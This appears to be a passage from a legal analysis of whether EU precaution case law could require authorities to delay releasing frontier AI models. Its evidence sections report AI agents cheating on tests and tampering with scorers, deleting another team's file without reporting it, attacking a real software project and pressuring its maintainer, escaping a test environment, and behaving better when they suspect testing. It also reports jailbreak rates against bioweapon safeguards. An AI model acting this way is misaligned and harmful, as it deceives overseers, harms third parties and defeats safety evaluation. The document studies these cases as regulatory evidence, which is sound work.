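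A claimant might try to save the second candidate by softening it to say that an authority must delay a product when solid evidence raises serious doubts about its safety and the likely harm outweighs the benefits. This version needs far fewer details and closely resembles what the court in *Artegodan* said about medicines. However, it lacks general scope if the claimant limits it to AI, and if it applies to all products, it also covers cars, toys and cosmetics, each of which has its own legislation about when authorities must step in. A judge could hardly adopt such a broad rule in a case about one AI model without disturbing those laws.

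The softened rule would work best as a guide to interpreting the Commission's existing power under the AI Act, because the judge would not need to announce a new principle.

### Where precaution has gone since *Artegodan*

The court in *Artegodan* claimed that precaution applies in all the Community's spheres of activity. Courts have since applied it well beyond medicines, including to new technologies. They have mostly used it to defend restrictions.

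In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a British seller of electronic cigarettes challenged the EU's 2014 rules on them. The products were then fairly new, and their long-term effects were uncertain. Among other things, the rules capped nicotine content and required manufacturers and importers to notify the authorities six months before putting a new product on the market. The company argued that the EU was treating a less harmful product more strictly than tobacco in some respects. The Court of Justice upheld the rules. It held that the legislature must take account of precaution, which it described as a reason lawmakers may act before a risk becomes fully apparent.

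Precaution therefore justified a measure in *Pillbox 38*, but nobody asked the court whether the EU could lawfully have left e-cigarettes unregulated. Druzin and colleagues cite the case in support of a duty to regulate AI, but it is much better authority for a power to do so. The EU could cite *Pillbox 38* to defend a law requiring six months' notice before the release of a frontier model, but the case would give little support to a claimant who wanted judges to create that requirement.

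*Nordic Info* (2023) extended precaution from the sale of goods to the movement of people. In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Belgium banned non-essential travel to countries it classed as high-risk, which briefly included Sweden. Nordic Info, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia, cancelled its summer trips there and later sued the Belgian state for its losses. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows such a ban if the rules are clear, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It reasoned that a member state must be able to protect public health without waiting for full proof of the danger.

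Here too, precaution helped to justify a serious restriction, this time of free movement, which is among the most important rights in EU law. A developer's interest in an early release would probably not get stronger protection. But the word "must" in the court's reasoning describes a freedom that governments need to have, so it does not mean that Belgium would have broken EU law by letting people travel to Sweden.

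*Confédération paysanne* (2018) is the most useful of these cases for a claimant. EU legislation requires an environmental risk assessment and official consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism. It exempts organisms that breeders produce by mutagenesis, which causes mutations in a plant's own genes without inserting foreign DNA. When lawmakers wrote the exemption in 2001, breeders mostly used radiation or chemicals to cause these mutations. Newer techniques can alter chosen genes much more precisely. A French farmers' union and other associations argued that the exemption should not cover crops made with these newer techniques.

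The Court of Justice agreed. The legislation's preamble connects the exemption to methods with a long safety record, and the newer techniques had none. The court thought these techniques might carry risks similar to inserting foreign genes, and that a wide exemption would fail to respect the precautionary principle, so developers needed consent for the new crops.

Precaution helped to require a measure in *Confédération paysanne*, but through a statute that already had a system of consent and already referred to precaution. The judges only had to decide whether that system covered the new techniques. The AI Act also has limits on its scope that a court could interpret. Article 2(8), for instance, generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a company used a powerful unreleased model throughout its business and called this development, a court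 could cite *Confédération paysanne* in favour of a narrow reading of the exclusion. Under that reading, the company would have obligations to test and mitigate, but it would still not need permission, because the Act has no system of consent.

The advocate general in that case, Michal Bobek, went further, suggesting that the legislature may have to keep its legislation reasonably up to date, especially where precaution is relevant. The court did not need to decide whether the directive was still valid, so it neither adopted nor rejected the idea. If the court did adopt it, a claimant could argue that rapid progress in AI had made parts of the AI Act obsolete. Even then, a finding that a law is out of date would return the matter to the legislature and would not by itself stop a release.

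### Has the Court of Justice called precaution a general principle?

The General Court has used the label since *Artegodan*, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have adopted it in its own reasoning. It came close in *Fidenato*, the Italian maize case, when it described precaution as a general principle of food law. That phrase comes from the General Food Law of 2002, which lists precaution among the field's principles. The phrase does not mean that precaution ranks with the treaties.

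A similar difference survives in company law. Mazur argues in *Equal Treatment of Shareholders Following the Audiolux Case* that the *Audiolux* judgment does not end the discussion of whether equal treatment of shareholders is a general principle of corporate law. A principle can organise one field of legislation without having constitutional status.

Still, the Court of Justice treats precaution as much more than a rule of food law. According to Ferri, the Court has gradually connected precaution to the treaty's article on public health, notably in *Gowan* (2010), a case about restrictions on a fungicide. In *Blaise*, the weedkiller case, it reviewed the validity of an EU regulation against the precautionary principle, which a court can do only if the principle ranks above the regulation. In health, then, precaution already functions much like a general principle, whether or not the Court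 calls it one.

Ferri credits *Artegodan* with making precaution a general principle. The environmental lawyer Eloise Scotford is more sceptical of treating it as a free-standing rule. In *Environmental Principles and the Evolution of Environmental Law* (2017), she argues that environmental principles have no single legal role. In the EU courts, their effect depends on the treaty provisions and legislation in each case, and judges mostly use them to interpret texts and inform established tests of review.

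Scotford's account fits the later cases better. The court used precaution to help interpret an exemption in *Confédération paysanne* and as part of a proportionality review in *Pillbox 38*. Her account fits less easily with the direct review of legislation in *Blaise*.

Ferri describes a trend that also supports her argument. Courts once examined precaution and proportionality separately but have increasingly assessed them together, to the point where proportionality sometimes absorbs precaution. In *BASF Agro* (2018), a dispute over the insecticide fipronil, the General Court called the Commission's obligation to carry out an impact assessment before taking precautions "ultimately no more than a specific expression of the principle of proportionality". The Commission had not carried out the assessment, so the court annulled its restrictions.

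This trend is unhelpful to anyone who wants to force an authority to act, because proportionality is a test for measures, and an authority that has done nothing has taken no measure to test.

The dispute over the label "general principle" matters less for the gravest AI risks than one might expect. A claimant who fears a pathogen can cite the public health cases, which the Court of Justice has endorsed without relying on that label. The label would matter more for a danger to safety that is hard to describe as a health risk, such as losing control of a system that has not yet injured anyone. The claimant would then need the broad statement in *Artegodan*, which has only the General Court's authority behind it.

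## Whether the evidence about frontier AI would be enough

A claimant who persuades a court that precaution covers dangerous AI models still needs enough evidence about a particular model. *Pfizer*, a dispute over an antibiotic in animal feed, is the best guide to how much evidence is enough. The Court of First Instance decided it on 11 September 2002, eleven weeks before *Artegodan*.

### The antibiotic in *Pfizer*

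For many years farmers gave animals very low doses of antibiotics to make them reach slaughter weight sooner and on less feed. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use against human infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to people through food, and that the related human medicines would stop working.

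Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed after a report by its veterinary laboratory. As Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*, the laboratory admitted that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so there was no "acute threat to public health". It worried that doctors might need these drugs later and find that resistance had already spread.

The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify the ban. It thought a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance moves from livestock to people. A week later the Danish authorities produced a study on live rats with new evidence of the transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

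The Council banned virginiamycin anyway in December 1998, along with three other antibiotics. It described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer sued, arguing that the institutions had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and put political expediency ahead of science, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The court's president had already refused to suspend the ban during the litigation, reasoning that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

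The court accepted part of Pfizer's legal argument, holding that an authority may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Court of First Instance explained why in its twin judgment of the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). Nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future risk, so if a hypothetical danger were enough, an authority could ban any additive. The available scientific data must therefore adequately support the risk, though they need not prove it.

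Pfizer still lost. The institutions had three scientific studies pointing to a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in people, and bodies including the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. Resistance is virtually irreversible. Pfizer argued that doctors could turn to newer antibiotics, but the court replied that doctors benefit from having several. Pfizer also argued that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems, and the court replied that protecting especially vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. The institutions did not have to wait for more research or for people to fall ill before acting.

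The committee's advice was contrary to the Council's decision, but the court held that the committee only advised and that the decision belonged to bodies with political responsibility. An institution may depart from expert advice if it gives specific reasons that are at least as scientific as the advice. The Council met this requirement partly because it had relied on the committee's own analysis and drawn a different conclusion from it. The committee's dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules of procedure. Normally the institutions would have needed a proper opinion on the study, but the court found that they already knew enough to use it.

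In *Pfizer* the court upheld a ban although experts had advised against it, and in *Artegodan* it annulled a withdrawal although experts had recommended it. On the evidence, at least, the different results make sense, because the Council in *Pfizer* had recent research that pointed to a harm, while the medicines committee in *Artegodan* had reached a new conclusion from old data.

### A checklist from the two judgments

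Together, the judgments suggest four steps for deciding whether the evidence justifies holding back a product. No court has applied these steps to AI, so the last column extends them beyond the case law.

| Step | Source | What an authority would have to establish about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A specific risk | *Artegodan* | Which model or ability would cause which harm to health, safety or the environment, and how |
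| Data behind it | *Pfizer* | Scientific findings that other experts can check, from sources that are competent and independent |
| Reasonable doubt | *Artegodan* | Solid evidence that raises serious doubts about safety, even if important questions remain open |
| Unfavourable benefit/risk balance | *Artegodan* | Expected harm that outweighs the benefits, including those lost by delay |

An authority that passes all four steps has a good defence if the developer sues, but a claimant who wants to compel a reluctant authority to act has to show more. The Council could probably have lawfully followed its committee and left virginiamycin on the market, because the uncertainty that permitted the ban was also a respectable reason to wait. An authority has a duty to act only if legislation requires action and the evidence is strong enough that waiting is no longer reasonable.

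### An expert's estimate of extinction

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to behave as their developers intend, at Anthropic. He also judged current models low-risk.

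The estimate is one well-informed person's judgment, with no experimental design or sample for a court to examine. It is also weak on the first step of the checklist, because it identifies a harm without connecting it to a product. To stop a model's release, an authority would have to explain how that model adds to the 10 per cent. The developer's lawyers could quote Hubinger's view of current models in support of the release.

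The second step is even harder. Hubinger has presumably seen a lot of data, but nobody else can check how he got from it to his personal estimate. He also isn't independent, because he works for a developer. His employer might lose from tighter regulation, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but the court in *Pfizer* wanted scientific advice to be independent and transparent as well as excellent.

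If the authority could skip those steps and go straight to the balance, the estimate would always decide the outcome. A 10 per cent chance of killing some eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than the benefits of any AI model could offset. But even a 0.01 per cent chance would amount to 800,000. Anybody could then stop any technology by making up a small probability that it would cause extinction, which is much the same problem as a zero-risk standard creates.

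Expert opinion would be stronger evidence if a panel of independent specialists explained how a named model might escape its developer's control, cited the tests that worried them, and gave a range of probabilities with reasons. Their opinion would then resemble the international recommendations in *Pfizer*. Even a minority of the panel would deserve attention under the Commission's Communication, provided that it was credible.

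### Cheating rates in safety tests

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

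OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Given the width of that interval, small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

These results are fairly good data. Gray Swan gives every model the same tasks, keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes the results. A court would want to know that the company also sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

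But a deleted file doesn't endanger public health, so a claimant needs further evidence to connect cheating with a serious harm. Faisal provides some, reporting that Anthropic researchers found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This finding is a little like the rat study in *Pfizer*, because it shows how a small problem can become a larger one. It doesn't establish that a model with a high cheating rate will do anything lethal. It would take much less evidence to justify keeping such a model away from unsupervised work in a hospital pharmacy than to justify keeping it off the market.

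Other studies have produced quite different rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden "flag" (a piece of text that proves it broke in) while staying within set limits. Every model the institute checked had cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records.

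| Study | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs of everyday agent tasks that involved cheating | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| UK institute, as reported by The Next Web | Cyber test runs that involved cheating, out of 475 per model | 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models |
| Dreadnode, as reported by Kouremetis | Successful hacking runs that involved cheating, with no instruction against it | 37.1% across all models |
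| An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, cited by Kouremetis | Logs from one hacking benchmark that involved cheating | 0.3% |

Much of the variation must come from what each study counted and how hard the auditors looked. If an authority cited only the highest figure, critics could say it had chosen its evidence to fit the result. It would do better to explain why one test is closer to the model's intended use than the others.

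Kouremetis also helps the developers' case by showing that a test can overstate a dangerous skill if the model looks up the answer. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the hacking tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. This is only partly reassuring, since some models found the answers by searching the testing infrastructure itself. The strictest instructions against cheating cut its rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

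The part of Gray Swan's tracker more useful to someone worried about pathogens measures how well a model's safeguards hold against people who try to trick it into helping with biological weapons. The chance that one attempt will break the safeguards is 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of getting through at least once in 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. It might take fewer, because Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

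These figures identify a model, a harm and part of how the model could cause that harm, but they don't establish that the answers would help a novice make a weapon. A claimant who could also establish that, for example with a laboratory study of novices, would have a strong case on the first three steps.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. According to the institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) classes this as a supply-chain attack, an attack that corrupts a component other people's programs rely on. The institute reported that no harm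 resulted.

OpenAI agents misbehaved in the institute's tests too. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes unauthorised actions online by agents from both companies. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) mentions an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that the targets were "real people and organizations".

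The institute then replayed the scenario. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. When the researchers asked separately, it often acknowledged that attacking would be harmful. These results weaken the most obvious innocent explanation, that the model thought everything was a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested.

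This evidence meets much more of the checklist. It includes a named model, a method of attack and an identifiable victim. The data consist of recorded actions and repeated trials from a public body. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which a developer has little reason to exaggerate. A link to public health is still missing because the target was a software project, but the gap is small, since hospitals and water companies run on the same kind of software.

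The developer has its best answer at the fourth step. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, but an ordinary customer would use it with the safeguards on. The test is therefore good evidence against releasing the model without safeguards, and against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence against a hosted version with working safeguards and monitoring.

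A single incident could also be a fluke, but there was another in the same month. OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which the testers had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

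Two other sources provide weaker evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data, but in scenarios the researchers had constructed. It shows that such conduct is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints from ordinary use, and rates 121 of them as severe and most as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and there is no record of how many tasks went well. An authority could use them to decide what to investigate, but hardly to justify a ban.

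### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model, Kestrel, in three weeks. The figures here are invented. A public institute has tested Kestrel with its safeguards off on replicas of hospital networks, and Kestrel took control of the network in 18 of 60 attempts. The best model already available for download succeeded in one of 60. Assume the Commission has the power to order a delay.

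Criminals could download Kestrel and use it to lock a hospital's records. Emergency patients could then have to go elsewhere, and some could die on the way. This risk is specific because the Commission can identify the model, the ability criminals would use, how the harm would happen and who would suffer it. The harm would be to public health.

*Data behind it.* The institute checks the 18 successes for cheating and finds that Kestrel had read the password from the testing system in six of them. That leaves 12 genuine successes, a rate of 20 per cent, still far above the older model's. The institute publishes its methods and has no commercial tie to the developer.

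The Commission also consults a panel of independent scientists, which thinks the evidence is insufficient because the replicas had no human defenders and there are no figures for attacks on monitored networks. The committee gave the Commission similar advice about virginiamycin. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission may disagree, but it needs a scientific reason and can't just say that it prefers to be careful. For example, it might cite a survey showing that a third of small hospitals have nobody watching their networks at night.

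A fair-minded expert who read the institute's results would have serious doubts about publishing Kestrel's weights. Those doubts would be reasonable even though nobody knows how many attacks Kestrel would make possible.

*Benefit/risk balance.* The Commission's experts estimate that immediate publication would lead to between 10 and 60 deaths from disrupted care over the next year. A three-month delay, during which hospitals install fixes for the flaws Kestrel found, would prevent about half of them. Meanwhile, the developer can offer the model on its own servers with safeguards, so most users keep most of the benefit. The experts think the delay would cause at most two deaths, fewer than the five or so it would prevent even on their lowest estimate.

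The Commission could therefore order the delay and expect a court to uphold it. The last step could easily have had a different result. If hospitals were not allowed to send network data to an outside company, they would have to run Kestrel on their own machines to find the flaws, and the delay would hold up repairs as well as attacks. Giving a few hundred hospitals and security firms the weights early might then be better than either publishing them or waiting, though each extra copy could be stolen.

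Now suppose the Commission decides not to intervene, and a patients' group sues. The evidence is the same, but the panel's advice now helps the Commission, which can reply that it examined the results and followed its scientists. The group's case would be much stronger if the panel had recommended the delay and the Commission had ignored that recommendation, or if the Commission had never looked at the institute's report.

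In either dispute, the judges would consider the facts that were or should have been available when the Commission decided, as the Court of First Instance put it in *Alpharma*. A reassuring study that appears a month later would not make the delay unlawful, though the Commission would have to review it. Because facts that "should have been" available count, the Commission would have to keep up with a fast-moving field. An authority that relied on last year's tests when newer ones had already been published could lose for that reason alone.

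### Is new data necessary if nobody approved the model?

In *Artegodan*, the companies won on the evidence because the Commission had nothing new. A developer might raise the same objection if a delay rested on facts everybody had known for a year. The objection would probably fail, because the reasons for requiring new evidence don't apply to AI models.

The Court of First Instance derived the rule from the medicines directives and from the fact that an authority had already found each drug's balance favourable. No authority has made such a finding about a frontier model, so an authority that acts on old data would be assessing the model for the first time.

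Even where products need approval, whether new data is required depends on the legislation. The directive on feed additives allowed a member state to suspend an approved additive temporarily because of "new information" or "a reassessment of existing information". If EU law lets authorities reassess old evidence about an approved product, it is hard to see why precaution in general should forbid them to assess old evidence about an unapproved one for the first time.

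*Alpharma* also helps the claimant on a smaller point. The court thought that acting on a purely hypothetical risk was even less appropriate where the legislation already required prior authorisation, because that system is itself a form of precaution. AI models have no such system, so this additional reason for restraint does not apply to them. The main rule still applies, so conjecture would not be enough to justify action against an AI model, just as it is not enough for an antibiotic.

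The lack of an approval system also weakens the claimant's case, because no developer has had to submit trials that the authority could check for signs of problems.

Something like the *Artegodan* rule might return in one situation, where the AI Office evaluates a model, tells the developer that it has no concerns, and changes its mind six months later without any new result. The developer could fairly demand an explanation. Since the Court of Justice's 2012 judgment in the damages case, a documented change in expert opinion might be a sufficient explanation, at least if that ruling extends beyond medicines.

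Data about one AI model can count against another for some dangers but not for others. In *Alpharma* the institutions had never asked the committee about bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic in that case. The court let them rely on what they knew about similar antibiotics, and on reliable reports from other bodies, because the worry was the same for every antibiotic that both farmers and doctors used. By the same reasoning, if people can remove the safeguards from every downloadable model in a few hours, an authority doesn't have to prove it again for each new one. Cheating rates don't carry over in the same way, because even two models from one developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

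### From cyberattack to extinction

Researchers have watched AI agents do most of what a serious cyberattack requires. The agents have broken into a real company, deceived real people, and tried to secretly insert malicious code into a real project. A claimant would still have to show that a released model would do this on a larger scale or for a criminal, and that people would get hurt. On the second point, there is plenty of evidence from ordinary cybercrime that attacks on hospitals hurt people. For a model that performs like Kestrel, a claimant could plausibly satisfy the whole checklist, and the remaining obstacles to a duty would be legal.

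Extinction requires several more things that nobody has seen. An AI system, or somebody using it, would have to aim at mass killing or at something that leads to it. The system would need a means that works almost everywhere, and it would have to defeat every attempt to stop it. Tests of deception and sabotage are relevant to whether it could defeat those attempts, and perhaps to what it would aim at. But even excellent evidence that a model deceives its testers would not show that the other conditions would be met, and a court that followed *Pfizer* would probably call them conjecture.

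The seriousness of the harm gives the claimant only limited help. In *Alpharma*, the court allowed authorities to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be when they decide which risks are unacceptable. A graver harm can therefore justify action at a lower probability, but some data must still support that probability.

People also disagree about the two risks for different reasons. Nobody would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so that dispute is almost entirely about whether evidence supports the figure. The evidence on cyberattacks is much better, but reasonable authorities may differ over how many extra attacks to accept in return for a useful model. Judges normally leave that choice to them, which can make it difficult to compel an authority to act even on a well-documented risk.

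People who fear extinction can reply, as Druzin and colleagues do, that proof would come too late. *Pfizer* partly supports this reply, because it lets authorities act before the harm occurs, and at very short notice when a full assessment is impossible. But the court still required some scientific indication of the danger.

A more troubling version of the reply is that the tests may stop working when they matter most. In the British institute's replays, the newer Claude models attacked less and talked more about being tested, and it is hard to know how much of the drop in attacks came from suspecting a test. CyberScoop reports that models often fail to acknowledge their cheating, which makes it difficult for the institute to verify its own work. A capable model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would produce reassuring data and still be dangerous, so a regulator that required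 a bad result before acting might never get one.

A court could partly meet this concern without abandoning the checklist. If researchers can show that a particular model recognises tests and behaves better in them, an authority has real data about that model and a reason to distrust the developer's favourable results. Those data might well justify delaying the model's release until testers have found conditions that it does not recognise as tests, though they would not justify a permanent ban on the theory that it might kill everyone.

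The approach offers no protection against a sudden danger that gives no measurable warning. Anyone who expects such a danger needs a law that makes developers prove safety before release, so that a lack of evidence counts against them.

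## Who would be bound and what a court could order

Even with good evidence that a model like Kestrel is dangerous, someone who wants to stop its release must sue an authority or company that owes a duty, in a court that can order a useful remedy. The patients' group in the Kestrel example would probably fail to meet these requirements before any judge looked at the hospital tests.

### Public authorities

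The duty in *Artegodan* falls on "the competent authorities". General principles of EU law bind the EU's institutions in everything they do, but they bind a member state only when it acts within the scope of EU law, such as when it applies an EU regulation. A national regulator that checks recruitment software under the AI Act has to respect these principles, but a defence ministry that buys a model purely for military use probably doesn't, because the Act excludes military systems.

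The Commission is the most important authority for frontier models because it alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A national government that wanted to delay a model itself would need legislation allowing it to. In *Fipa Group* (2015), Italian ministries wanted the owners of polluted land to take preventive and remedial measures against pollution they had not caused. Italian law imposed no such obligation, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the lack of one was compatible with the treaty's environmental principles, including precaution.

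The Court found no conflict with EU law. In the passage quoted in GAVC Law's *FIPA, Tws Automation and Ivan*, it held that authorities cannot rely on Article 191(2) to impose preventive measures "in the absence of any national legal basis". A claimant could reply that the ruling concerns the treaty article, while the principle in *Artegodan* is autonomous, but it would be odd for an unwritten principle to give authorities more power over private owners than the written clause that inspired it.

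### Why a direct duty on developers is harder to reach

If an authority needs legislation before it can impose precautions on a landowner, the precautionary principle can hardly impose them on a software company by itself. The Court of Justice has occasionally applied general principles between private parties, as in *Mangold*, but there the principle only displaced a conflicting national rule. Using a principle to create a new obligation is harder, and the shareholders in *Audiolux* failed to do it. In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the Court held that even a written right in the EU's Charter, workers' right to information and consultation, could not by itself bind a private employer because it needed legislation to make it specific, and the precautionary principle needs such legislation at least as much.

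The duty in *Artegodan* also suits a public body better than a company. Taking "appropriate measures" requires someone who can choose between a warning and a ban and weigh a whole population's health against economic interests. A developer can hold back its own model but not a rival's.

Article 55 of the AI Act already obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a claimant would do better to rely on it. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit grower must be able to bring civil proceedings against a competitor that sold grapes in breach of EU quality standards. A national court might likewise let someone sue a developer for breaching Article 55. The developer would argue that the Act leaves enforcement to the Commission, and no court is known to have decided the question.

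### Negligence and product liability

National negligence law can apply to a developer without any general principle. The details vary, but the claimant normally must show that the developer owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and caused the harm as a result. The harm must have been foreseeable, a much lower standard than certainty, so negligence law already contains some precaution.

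The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer €5 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack causing €20 billion of damage. The expected loss of €20 million exceeds the cost of testing, so releasing the model without the tests would be negligent. Courts rarely calculate like this, and nobody may know the probability of an attack for a new model. A judge would more likely ask what a careful developer would have done after a credible warning. If the company had promised in its own safety framework to delay release in that situation and then released the model anyway, the framework would count against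 it.

If a criminal uses the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. English law usually accepts such arguments, but it makes exceptions. In *Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders escaped and damaged a yacht while the officers supervising them slept, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owner a duty of care. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position to the officers, because it can watch its users and cut them off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, but a claimant could argue that publishing them was careless.

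Negligence law mostly provides compensation after the harm, which is little use if a catastrophe causes far more damage than the developer could pay for. Courts can sometimes intervene earlier. In 2021 a Dutch court used the unwritten standard of care in Dutch civil law to order Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but would not set a percentage, and the campaigners who had brought the case appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. A court would probably be similarly reluctant to set how long a developer must delay an AI model.

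Victims could also claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They must prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that the company was careless. It is unclear whether a model that helped a criminal would count as defective. A company normally escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so here scientific uncertainty protects the company. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

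### Who could sue an EU institution

A claimant who wants the Commission to act has several possible routes, and each gives a different result.

| Route | Who can use it | What success brings |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment (Article 263 of the treaty) | Member states and the main EU institutions; others only if they pass a strict test | The decision ceases to exist |
| Failure to act (Article 265) | Member states and EU institutions; others under similar limits | A declaration that the institution broke the law |
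| Reference from a national court (Article 267) | A national judge with a real dispute to decide | A ruling on what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid |
| Environmental internal review | Environmental groups and, since 2023, large enough groups of citizens | The institution must reconsider, and its reply can go to court |
| Damages (Articles 268 and 340) | Anyone who has suffered a loss | Compensation |

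Article 266 requires the institution to comply with an annulment or a declaration of failure to act, but the institution decides how. A court could therefore rule that the Commission's refusal to intervene was unlawful, and the Commission could respond with more tests even if the claimant wanted a ban.

The developer has the easiest access to court. As the addressee of a Commission order to delay a model, it can sue for annulment within two months. A member of the public who thinks the Commission has been too lenient must normally show "direct and individual concern" to sue. The Court of Justice set that test in *Plaumann* (1963), where a German importer challenged a decision on customs duties for clementines. He failed because anybody could import clementines, so nothing distinguished him from everyone else the decision might affect.

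The *Plaumann* test perversely makes it harder for any one person to sue when a danger threatens more people. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change may affect each person differently, but held that this did not distinguish the claimants in the way that *Plaumann* requires. The patients' group in the Kestrel example would have the same problem, since attacks on hospitals could affect anyone who might fall ill.

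A company that builds products on somebody else's model has a slightly better chance, though it seldom wants that model delayed. The AI Act gives such a company a right to complain to the AI Office about infringements, and in competition law complainants can often challenge the rejection of their complaint.

Member states and the European Parliament do not have to show any special concern. A government is therefore the most realistic claimant, as Sweden showed when it challenged the approval of paraquat.

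### Sweden and the endocrine disruptors

Sweden also brought the best-known recent case about a failure to take precautions. It concerned endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. A 2012 regulation on biocides, which are products that kill or control harmful organisms, in principle forbids the approval of active substances with endocrine-disrupting properties. It required the Commission to set scientific criteria for identifying those properties by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from the member states, intervened in support of Sweden, according to its *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016).

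The Commission explained that, in the summer of 2013, critics had said its proposed criteria had no scientific basis and would affect the internal market. It also said it wanted to analyse the impact of the possible solutions first. The court rejected both reasons, according to its press release, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (General Court of the European Union, 2015). The regulation imposed a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation", and nothing in it made the deadline depend on an impact analysis. The legislature had already balanced health against the internal market, and the Commission could not reconsider that balance.

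Sweden won because of the wording, which the General Court thought so clear that there was no reason to interpret it in light of its context or purpose. The court therefore did not need to rely on the precautionary principle. The obligation was also only to adopt criteria, and the judgment did not ban any chemicals.

Article 93 of the AI Act is very different, because it says that the Commission "may" act and sets no deadline. The reasoning could even help the Commission in an AI case. If the Commission must respect the legislature's balance when the text says "shall", a court would probably respect that balance when the text leaves the choice to the Commission.

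The procedure is also slow. Before suing, a claimant must formally call on the institution to act and give it two months to respond. For private claimants, a reply that states the institution's position usually ends the action, even if it is a refusal. They then have to challenge the refusal under Article 263, where the *Plaumann* test for standing applies.

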